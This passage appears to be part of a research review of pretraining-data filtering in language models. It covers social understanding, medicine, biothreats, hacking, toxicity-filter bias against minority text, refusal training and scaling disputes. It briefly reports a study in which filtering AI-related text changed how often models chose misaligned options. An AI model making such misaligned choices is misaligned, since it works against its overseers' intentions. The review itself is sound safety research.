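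*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) tracks the same ability through the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. Models performed above chance only if they were large enough and had trained for long enough, and the ability appeared relatively late in pretraining. It was also fragile, because the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character even when the character knew the truth.

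These studies compared models trained on ordinary corpora. No published matched run appears to have removed text about people, minds or social life. In one of the nearest experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources, such as books, from the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, and found that books and varied web text helped most with question answering. But removing books doesn't remove all text about people, because the remaining web pages and legal opinions still describe what people want and why they quarrel. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on the training examples for each test, which could restore a weakened skill.

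Two other studies report scores on SocialIQA, a set of three-choice questions about everyday social situations, where guessing gives 33 per cent. In *RedPajama* (2024), models of 1.6 billion parameters trained on three differently filtered web corpora scored between 40 and 42 per cent. The filters selected pages by quality instead of subject, and none of the models was far above chance. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used unlearning to remove one source at a time from a trained model. Across nine of the sources, the score ranged from 41 to 46 per cent. Removing code in the C programming language lowered the score most, more than removing books did. C code can't teach much about social life, so the differences are probably noise or general damage from the unlearning.

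A model's expected role comes both from what the pretraining text says about AIs and from post-training, which teaches the model to speak as an AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* changed how often models picked the misaligned option, which shows the influence of pretraining text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the influence of post-training in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters by counting phrases in their training text. "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, on which Pythia trained, and it is rare in Dolma, the source of OLMo 2's pretraining text. It is common in the conversations that OLMo 2's developers chose for supervised fine-tuning, which total about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

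In Šekrst's tests, this small amount of text was enough to make first-person AI language the default, but the tuned models went back to much of their earlier behaviour without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. A tuned model described an ordinary human day when asked for its own diary, and produced AI-themed entries 12 times out of 25 when asked to write as a fictional AI. A pretraining filter could therefore change what a model associates with the word "AI", but later training can still teach the model that the word applies to it.

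### How removed knowledge comes back

The simplest way for removed text to survive is as a near copy elsewhere in the corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers trained a model, collected passages it could complete word for word, removed them from the corpus and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches of 50 tokens, the new model could still complete up to 40 per cent of the passages. Deleting matches of five tokens reduced this to about 1 per cent. Every surviving passage they checked had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. For example, a standard licence notice with a different company name in the middle would escape the 50-token filter.

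A small amount of leftover text can be enough when a model already knows most of what it needs. The French phrases left in GPT-2's English pages came to only about 10 megabytes, or 0.025 per cent of its 40-gigabyte corpus. On a standard test scored from 0 to 100, the model still scored 11.5 when translating French into English, but only 5 when translating English into French. Its good English probably explains the difference, because a model that recognises a few French words can guess a plausible English sentence around them. Filtered knowledge may return in the same uneven way, so that a model can understand or recognise something it can't yet produce.

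A model can also infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI models on the distances between known cities and a city with a code name. The models could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. Each distance alone gives little information, so the models had to combine evidence from separate training examples. This worked less reliably when the model was smaller or the hidden fact was more complicated.

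Nobody has shown the same effect in a model pretrained on filtered text. If it does occur there, a capable model could work out the usual methods of fraud from court reports, victims' complaints and crime novels, even if every guide to fraud were deleted. More capable models should also be better at this kind of inference.

### What almost every document teaches

Corpus support, Marosi and Antal's measure of how much of a skill the rest of the corpus teaches, can roughly predict what a model will keep after filtering. In their chess models, it was as low as 0.015 for replies to check. Suppose a specialist fact also has a support of 0.015, while guessing what someone wants has a support of 5 because nearly every story, review and email involves it. If a model trained on everything is right 90 per cent of the time on both, removing all the dedicated examples would lower its accuracy to 12 per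 cent on the fact but only to 88 per cent on the social skill.

This extrapolates from chess and web text, and the 5 is invented. Nobody has measured corpus support for a social skill, and it isn't obvious how to. No program can find every sentence that teaches how people act on their beliefs. If all those sentences count as the skill's own examples, little other text is left to support it. The skill would then survive mainly because a filter can't remove its examples without deleting most of the corpus.

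Some evidence does support the extrapolation. Removing whole chess games that contained a check caused 78 to 87 per cent of the delay that Marosi and Antal found when they thinned out only the replies to check, leaving the same share. So deleting whole documents, as most developers would, had a similar effect to the finer method.

The chess results also suggest that filtering could weaken some parts of "understanding people" more than others, since practice with one kind of reply to check did not carry over to another. A model trained on any large corpus can probably guess that a disappointed customer wants a refund. Knowledge of how interrogators get a confession, or which pressure tactics work on lonely people, is more specialized, and a filter could reduce it. That would remove some tools for manipulation, but the model would probably keep the general ability to predict reviewers, which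 worries Kumar and Garrabrant most.

### Models that stop in 1930

Training a model only on old text excludes modern subjects more thoroughly than a blocklist could. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of compute on web pages from FineWeb.

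The twin did better on standard tests on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes could write Python, a programming language created decades after the cutoff. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, although they improved slowly with size. All of the old-text models' correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A pre-1931 corpus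 contains almost nothing that helps with programming, and the general ability of these models made up for very little of that.

Some later text gets past a cutoff date because files can carry the wrong date and old books can have modern introductions. A classifier removed many such documents, but talkie still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Another check is how well a model predicts text from after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists ten models, most of them trained on old text, and for all of them this later text was harder to predict, by 19 to 42 per cent. The figure was 41 per cent for talkie and 42 per cent for Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is 2023. Such similar figures for such different cutoffs suggest that the measure depends a good deal on the texts chosen.

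Levine and colleagues report no test of how well talkie understands people. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 participants predicted the moral judgements of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who had talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. This result measures a change in the participants and shows little about what the model understands about them.

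Testing talkie could not settle the question about social text, because novels, newspapers and court cases from before 1931 are full of people. The cutoff also does not exclude all stories about dangerous artificial beings. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out almost all of humanity, appeared in English in the 1920s. Running the false belief task on talkie and its twin would still be worthwhile, because it would need no new training and would show whether the skill depends on modern web text.

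Talkie's post-training supports Šekrst's account of where the assistant role comes from. To avoid modern influence, the team began with examples from etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals and cookbooks. But they then used one Claude model to judge the answers and another to hold practice conversations, and an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process.

The twin is not strictly matched, since the two corpora also differ greatly in subject matter, according to talkie-lm, the project's software page. Yakura and colleagues add that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cutoff. The quality of the text differs too, because Talkie's corpus came from scanned pages. In a controlled test, text from conventional scanning software gave 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about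 70 per cent.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether filtering can make a model ignorant of people would require at least five models trained with the same recipe. One would train on the whole corpus. A lightly filtered model would train without documents about psychology, relationships, negotiation and persuasion. A heavily filtered model would also train without fiction, forum conversations and other text in which people act on wishes and beliefs, leaving mostly code, mathematics and technical writing. The other two would be controls, each matched to one of the filtered models, with the same amount of text removed at random and replaced in the same way.

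The heavily filtered model would probably be worse at almost everything, so the experimenters would have to compare the models at equal loss on technical text, much as Marosi and Antal compared chess models at equal background loss.

The models also have to be large enough for the unfiltered one to pass the false belief task. The two models in *Nothing from Something* (2026), which asks whether a language model can discover zero, each had 124 million parameters and took about two days to train on two GPUs. Rivière and Jones' results suggest that models this small would fail the task. Models the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining* might be large enough, and experimenters could first check whether its released unfiltered model passes. If each run cost as much as it did in that paper, five conditions with two seeds each would cost about $350,000.

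A narrower experiment could remove passages in which a character acts on a mistaken belief, train a model on the rest, and give it the false belief task. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) used this method to study grammar. It removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights", and tested whether a model trained on the rest still preferred "doesn't appear" to "don't appear" after such a subject. For the false belief experiment, a language model would have to label the passages to remove, and its mistakes would leave some of them in.

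Each kind of knowledge needs its own test. Cloze questions on psychology and AI would test the facts. To test the skill, the experimenters would need newly written false belief stories, each with a version in which the character knows the truth, and with both "thinks" and "looks" wordings. To test the role, they could ask the same questions with and without the label "AI" and with and without the chat format. They should also train each model on the removed text and count how many tokens it needs to catch up, because a model with a low score can be close to learning the skill.

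Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that filtering would make human approval better evidence of quality, but none of these tests measures that. To measure it, experimenters would train the unfiltered and filtered models further on human approval, then have new reviewers judge their answers to questions with known solutions. Suppose the reviewers approve 100 answers from each model, and 70 of the approved answers are correct for the unfiltered model, compared with 85 for the filtered model. If the two models were equally accurate overall, approval would then be more trustworthy for the filtered model.

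The lightly filtered model would be the best test of the extrapolation from chess. If the extrapolation holds, the model should lose many facts about psychology but do about as well as its random-removal control on the false belief task. If it did much worse on that task, explicit writing about minds would matter more for social understanding than the corpus-support argument implies.

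## What else is lost: benign and defensive abilities

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can unintentionally remove other abilities. The model may lose knowledge of neighbouring subjects, get worse at recognising and refusing harmful requests, or become less useful to defenders such as biosecurity staff and computer-security analysts. So far, the losses in neighbouring subjects have been in natural science. Chen and colleagues saw them with overly aggressive weapons filters, and Rathi and Radford saw slightly lower biology scores after token filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on school and college biology. Studies of toxicity filters show more clearly whose text is removed by mistake.

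### Text about and by minorities

C4, the web corpus used in several of the toxicity experiments, had already been filtered with a blocklist that deletes any page containing even one listed word. The list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without this filter. The blocklist had removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a medical article is at greater risk than a short advertisement.

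Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into clusters by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. They then used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each page to a variety of English. The blocklist had deleted 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A model built from tweets may class informal writing of any origin as African American English, and informal writing probably contains more swear words. This could explain part of the nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English, but probably not all of it.

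These figures describe a corpus and don't show what a model loses. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested that in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters for the same number of steps, one on C4 and three on versions of C4 that kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of its documents after filtering with the Perspective API. The most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

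Filtering raised loss more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), and filtering raised the loss more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap. Because these uneven effects appear across gender, ethnicity and dialect, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

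The Perspective API's errors probably explain much of this. When Welbl and colleagues had the most filtered model continue tweets, the API rated continuations of tweets in African American English as toxic more often than the others, while human raters found little difference between the dialects. In another test, 30 per cent of the model's outputs that the API scored as toxic contained the word "gay".

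Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified a finished GPT-2 model in several ways, without changing its pretraining data. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. They attribute this to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mark it as toxic, and much real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of these groups with abuse. Tagging or masking would not solve this, because both use the same labels.

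The problem persists in later filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that every word-list and classifier filter they tried removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Most developers don't publish their filters, so outsiders can't check them for the same fault.

### Harmful text and text on the same subject

A better classifier would separate harmful text from harmless discussion of the same subject. To try this, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft sorted web pages into three classes in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). "Toxic" pages promote harm or give instructions for it. "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally, as in a news report or a guide to recovering from addiction. "Safe" pages do neither. They classified a million pages each from Common Crawl (a raw archive of the web), C4 and FineWeb.

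| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Topical pages for each toxic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 |

A filter that removed everything on these subjects from FineWeb would delete nearly three neutral pages for every harmful one. These subjects make up a larger share of C4 and FineWeb than of the raw archive, partly because the two datasets' quality filters remove shopping sites, which leaves proportionally more news, health and law.

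The classes are hard to apply. On 491 pages labelled by experts, a carefully written prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o found 79 per cent of the toxic pages with 87 per cent precision, while the Perspective API found 51 per cent with 80 per cent precision. The prompt did poorly on hate and violence because news reports often quote hateful statements without endorsing them. The smaller classifier that Mendu and colleagues built for whole corpora did even worse on that category, with 59 per cent precision measured against the prompt's labels. They have not yet trained a language model on the sorted text, so the benefit of keeping the topical pages is unmeasured.

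Their distinction depends on the writer's intent. That works for hate speech, where a historian and a propagandist can use the same words for opposite purposes. It works much less well for dangerous knowledge, because a review article in a virology journal, written without harmful intent, can still teach a model what a weapons filter is meant to keep out.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

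A filtered model still has to respond when someone asks about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered chat models gave confident nonsense about botulism. A refusal would have been better, so the researchers fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and reply normally to general requests. They ran the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

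The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse general requests notably more often. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also answered the general requests. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

A rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the health questions, even after training to refuse them. A larger model would probably learn this simple rule much better, leaving less room for filtering to help. The document-filtered model's failure also depended on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests. It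 refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered and loss-masked models, and much less often than the token-removal model.

Earlier work on toxicity suggested that filtering should make refusals harder to teach, because a model that has read little toxic text is worse at recognising it. In Welbl and colleagues' strictest condition, the F1 of a toxicity classifier trained on the model's activations fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Rathi and Radford think medicine is different because a filtered model only needs to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it was not. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model can't recognise it this way. This may also be why document filtering did worse, since it leaves many medical words in the remaining pages, which makes medical text harder to distinguish from familiar text.

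Linear probes on the models' activations support this explanation. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered models, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Probes trained to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered and document-filtered ones. The token-filtered models could still tell either field from non-medical text, so they appear to represent medicine as one unfamiliar area with little detail.

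That is enough for a developer who wants the model to refuse all medical questions, but not for one who wants it to refuse questions about infectious disease and answer those about strokes. Larger models might do better. The test of medical fields used models with only 61 million parameters, and small token-filtered models were also the weakest at telling medical text from other text.

A model that relies on unfamiliarity to decide what to refuse might also refuse a question about a harmless subject that was rare in its training text, or answer a medical question phrased in everyday words. The refusal experiment could not detect the first problem, because its general requests came from a standard instruction set with the medical questions removed. A harder test would use questions from biochemistry, nutrition and psychology, which are close to medicine but outside the filter's definition.

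### What defenders would lose

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A public-health officer who wants help reporting on an unusual outbreak needs a model with knowledge of virology, but virology papers were among the main types of text that O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed. Text about vaccines, diagnosis and laboratory safety shares most of its vocabulary with text about diseases, so filters are likely to remove it too.

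Benign and harmful uses overlap even more in models trained on biological sequences, which predict the units of proteins or genomes. A developer can exclude viruses by organism, which is much easier than judging the subject of a web page. But a vaccine designer and an attacker could both want to know how a change to a viral protein affects its function. Both uses depend on the same training sequences, so a more accurate classifier would not separate them. The developer can only choose which viruses to leave out, for example by excluding those that infect people and keeping those that infect bacteria. A matched pair of sequence models would need a separate test on ordinary virology, because an average over all proteins would hide a loss confined to viruses.

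Computer security may be the hardest case. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, with offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as their example. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a simple tendency or a niche scientific topic. Several of them also worked on the biothreat filters, so this is not an independent judgement of that work.

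Administrators can use a published description of a software flaw to learn what to repair, and attackers can use it to learn what to look for. Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking (testing systems with the owner's permission) as topical text worth keeping, while hacking makes up about a third of their toxic pages on illegal activities. A tutorial and a toxic page could describe the same technique and differ only in whether the writer had permission. Keeping the tutorial leaves the technique in the training data, but deleting both pages removes material that security staff train on.

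Much of hacking skill also comes from ordinary programming. A model that can explain why a function crashes on unexpected input already has part of the skill needed to find a security flaw. Corpus support is probably much higher for hacking than for Marosi and Antal's chess skill, since code, manuals and bug reports all teach part of it. If so, deleting the pages about hacking would mainly remove the names of tools and known flaws, which a model with a search engine could look up, and leave most of the underlying ability. Deleting code as well would remove more of that ability, but it would ruin the model for programmers.

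Rathi and Radford concede that this kind of filter is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. For a company that keeps its weights private, they suggest giving the public a filtered model and giving vetted users a fully capable one. Anthropic has objected that this would mean pretraining twice. Rathi and Radford think a developer could instead teach the missing subject to a copy of the filtered model afterwards, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

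Their evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from runs in which they delayed the start of filtering. They did not test whether a filtered model later trained on medicine becomes as good at it as one that had the text throughout training. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that it might not, at least after a short period of training. When their document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers, it was still no better at answering medical questions. The vetted users might therefore get a model that writes fluently about their field but reasons poorly about it.

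### Why general tests can miss the loss

A total score can hide the loss of a specialist subject when few questions test it, as with machine learning in MMLU. Suppose an exam has 14,000 questions, 100 of them on virology, and filtering lowers a model's accuracy on the virology questions from 60 to 30 per cent. The overall score falls by only about 0.2 points, which most papers would not treat as a real difference.

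Average loss can hide even more. Welbl and colleagues make this point with a filter on a model's output that lets each text through with some probability. If every text has at least a probability *ε* of passing, the filter can make a text at most 1/*ε* times less likely. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−ln(*ε*) / *n*.

Suppose an output filter passes only 1 per cent of texts about female actors and nearly all other texts. For a 500-token text about female actors, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most 4.6/500, or about 0.009. That is less than half a per cent of the unfiltered model's loss on C4, which was 2.37, yet the system would write such texts about a hundred times less often. This limit applies only to output filters, but Welbl and colleagues warn that a small change in loss can hide similar harm when the training data is filtered.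 A filter can therefore be biased even if the loss differs little between groups, though a large difference does show bias.

Technical vocabulary has a similar effect. If filtering makes five specialist terms in a 500-token abstract a hundred times less likely, and the model predicts the other tokens as well as before, the average loss rises by 0.046, or about 2 per cent of 2.37. Those five terms may contain most of the information a specialist wanted from the abstract.

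A more sensitive test would use the harmless documents that the filter removed by mistake. Reviewers could identify them in a sample of the flagged text, and the experimenters could set aside some of each kind so that neither model trains on them. They would then measure both models' loss on the specialist terms and ask the models questions about the content. For a biothreat filter, vaccine researchers and public-health staff would be the right people to write those questions.

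## How the baseline, the measure and model size change the conclusion

According to Rathi and Radford, filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Marosi and Antal found that models that are better overall need less training to regain a withheld skill. Both findings can be true, because the researchers measured different things in different models. The main experiments differ in nearly every design choice.

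| Study | Parameters | Corpus | Removed | Refill | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Weapons-related text, share not published | Text from a larger pool | Unfiltered model | Margin above guessing on WMDP |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | DCLM, then a science-heavy mixture | 8.4% of pretraining documents | Repeats, plus cleared science in one model | Unfiltered model, circuit breaking | Biothreat questions before and after fine-tuning |
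| Rathi and Radford | 61M–1.8B | FineWeb-Edu | Medical text, 3–50% of tokens in one sweep | None for masked or hidden tokens | Unfiltered model, RMU | Compute slowdown |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113M–1.03B | FineWeb-Edu | Medical text, 20% of tokens | Remaining text only | Unfiltered model, RMU, suppression | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
| Marosi and Antal | 9.7M–7B | Chess games, web text | Up to all replies to check; subjects of 0.15–0.53% of web text | New games, in the chess filter | Model at the same background loss | Delay, and tokens needed to relearn |
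| Shilov and colleagues | 254M | English Wikipedia | Biology, 3.7% of tokens or more | More of the other articles | Unfiltered model, gradient masking | Compute slowdown |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | DCLM, then a new mixture | Text about AI, 9.3% of pretraining data | Repeats | Unfiltered model from the biothreat study | Misaligned choices |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5B | C4 | Toxic text, 5–39% | None | Model trained on all of C4 | Producing and recognising toxicity |
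| Li and colleagues | About 1B | C4 plus 4chan | Nothing (0–25% added) | Not needed | Model trained on C4 only | Toxicity after correction |

*M = million, B = billion.*

The shares removed are hard to compare, partly because of the refill. Marosi and Antal give a formula for a chess filter that discards each game containing a check with probability γ and takes a new game from the same source. In general form, if a share *p* of the text lies in documents that contain the target, the density of target text falls to

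*f* = (1 − γ) / (1 − *p*γ)

of its original level. In their chess data *p* is 0.942, because nearly every game contains a check. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those games still leaves the density at 66 per cent, since most of what survives, and most of the refill, again comes from games with a check. Reducing the density to 10 per cent takes a recall of 99.4 per cent. For a subject that appears in only 1 per cent of the text, a recall of 90 per cent is almost exactly enough. The same recall therefore achieves much less against a subject like human behaviour than against virology.

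### What "unfiltered" means

Every baseline with a known web corpus was trained on web text that had already been filtered. DCLM's standard release keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a blocklist had removed many pages from C4, and Rathi and Radford's "completely unfiltered" baseline was trained on pages selected for educational value. In these papers, "unfiltered" means only that the experimenters did not remove text on the subject they were studying.

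Selecting training data for quality before applying a subject filter can make the subject filter look more powerful. For example, Rathi and Radford chose educational pages, which gave their baseline more medical knowledge and so made a larger loss possible.

It is also unclear whether developers will keep using strict quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared random samples from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl with filtered versions of the same samples. On the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, the researchers tested five quality filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the tokens. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text where necessary, until more training stopped helping or they reached their compute limit. They wanted to measure how good a model each body of text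 could produce, whatever the compute, so they did not fix the number of training tokens as a matched pair does.

Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any of the five filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model looked unlikely ever to do better on the whole sample than on four of those versions. The measure was loss on three fairly clean collections, which should have favoured the quality filters, so low-quality test text doesn't explain the result.

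Raw text beat filtered text only with a great deal of compute. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text beat RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13 per cent of the text. It needed three passes with a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the full archive and estimated that raw text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pretraining. The estimate is rough because the full archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, although the measurements lay very close to the fitted lines. The researchers expect quality filtering to remain important where compute is the limiting factor.

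The matched experiments mostly had plenty of text but limited compute. A developer in that situation can replace deleted documents with little loss, which helps to explain why general ability hardly fell. A developer who had already used all the good text would lose training data with every deletion. But even the mildest filter that Mohri and colleagues tested removed half of the tokens, so their results don't show how much performance would fall if a filter removed 8 or 9 per cent. They also measured general prediction, and a model could match its baseline on that measure while lacking knowledge of one specialist subject.

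Without quality filtering, a developer's safety filter would have to screen about 48 times as much text as it would after the strictest of the five quality filters. If dangerous text were equally common in both cases and the safety filter had the same recall, about 48 times as many dangerous documents would get through. Over 70 per cent of the raw tokens also fail a simple test for English, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English.

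Large models also learned from very poor text. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when the researchers added documents with shuffled words to its training data. "France" and "Paris" still occur together in a shuffled page, which may be enough for a model to learn that they are connected. Badly extracted or garbled pages on a subject being filtered out may therefore be worth removing too.

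Mohri and colleagues also derive when a filter helps, assuming for simplicity that a model's prediction is a weighted vote among similar training examples. Restated in terms of odds, their result is that if a filter keeps a share *a* of the text supporting an answer and a share *b* of the similar text supporting other answers, the odds of that answer change by the factor *a*/*b*. A quality filter helps when *a* is larger than *b*, and a safety filter helps when *a* is smaller.

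Suppose a safety filter keeps 5 per cent of the text supporting an answer and 95 per cent of the rest, which divides the answer's odds by 19. An answer that had a probability of 80 per cent in the unfiltered model falls to 17 per cent, but one that had 99 per cent falls only to 84 per cent. In this calculation, the hardest facts to remove are those the corpus states with almost no competing answers. The calculation is the same as Marosi and Antal's without corpus support, so real filters would probably do somewhat worse.

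### The model on the other side of the comparison

Filtering can't push a multiple-choice score much below guessing, so the largest drop it can cause is roughly the gap between the unfiltered model's score and chance. Chen and colleagues' baseline model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the weapons questions, whereas Muse Spark scored 63 points above chance on the biology part of the same test. A small drop in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that filtering does little, and even if filtering reduces a weak model to chance, it might not do the same to a strong one.

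Rathi and Radford's headline claim, that filtering is ten times more robust to fine-tuning than unlearning, applies to removing tokens. Their advantage over unlearning was far smaller when they removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so the claim doesn't confirm O'Brien and colleagues' factor of more than ten.

Glarou and Jaggi measure suppression against document filtering, which makes the filter look weak even though it still contributes much of the effect. Without filtering, they explain, ordinary pretraining would keep teaching the medical knowledge that the suppression steps remove, and a large model might have the capacity for both. They suggest that token filtering could matter more at larger scale because it reduces this conflict further. They do not claim that their trends hold for dangerous subjects or for models larger than about a billion parameters.

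### Which question each measure answers

A test score, a loss and a compute slowdown all describe the model as released, but the slowdown can also be converted into a delay in years. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for recent frontier pretraining and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, which is 200-fold growth in about five years. At that pace, a 30-fold slowdown would put a filtered model roughly three years behind on the filtered subject. The calculation ignores better training methods, and nobody has measured the slowdown in models trained with that much compute. Still, a developer can use it to judge how long a filter delays an ability, assuming nobody trains the model further.

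Fine-tuning tokens measure how much further training it takes to remove that slowdown. This measure matters most once anyone can download the weights. The number of tokens can fall as models improve even while the slowdown grows, and the chess experiments help explain why. A company that keeps its weights private should care more about the slowdown, while one that publishes them has to consider both measures.

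In protein models, whether filtering seems to work better or worse at larger sizes depends on the measure, even within one study. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and tested how accurately they predicted which parts of a protein touch when it folds. After further training on viral proteins, larger filtered models regained more accuracy, which suggests that filtering becomes less effective with scale. But larger models also needed a bigger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, which suggests the opposite. Larger models probably had more accuracy to regain, so both results can be true. The statistical tests account for variation between proteins but not between training runs.

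Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that resistance to fine-tuning measures missing knowledge. In their analysis, a perfect filter guarantees that the weights contain no information about the particular documents it excluded. The model may still have learned much that helps with the subject from harmless text, and the guarantee doesn't limit how quickly it learns in later training. They had reversed the gap between the biothreat models by altering some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs, though fine-tuning every weight might give a different result.

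### The dispute over the largest models

No model in these comparisons whose size is published has more than 7 billion parameters, apart from talkie and its modern twin, which differ from each other in much more than a filter. People who doubt that filtering will protect far larger models can argue that a filter limited to weapons text may remove little ability, because a capable model can combine general biology and chemistry with whatever weapons text the filter missed. A filter broad enough to prevent that might ruin the model for legitimate science.

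O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat filters avoided this choice fairly well at 7 billion parameters. But the question is whether a model can reconstruct the missing knowledge, and a model of that size may be too weak to do so.

Search tools sharpen the disagreement. The biothreat study's reply, that a person with a search tool doesn't need the model, was stronger when most models only answered questions. An agent can compare the papers it finds and plan the next step, which a list of search results can't do, and filtering its pretraining data doesn't stop it from reading them. This supports O'Brien's later warning that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, though filtering may still be worth doing.

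A scaling study would settle part of this, but compute is the main obstacle. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. If each operation cost the same as it did for Tice and colleagues, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $3.5 million, and a matched pair about $7 million. Large companies could easily afford this, but most outside researchers can't.

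### A filter in a model of 2.8 trillion parameters

Since then, the closest thing to a frontier comparison has come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks that reward a model for success), while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5.

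The two versions aren't a matched pretraining pair, because Moonshot AI removed the hacking material from the midtraining text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so both versions probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

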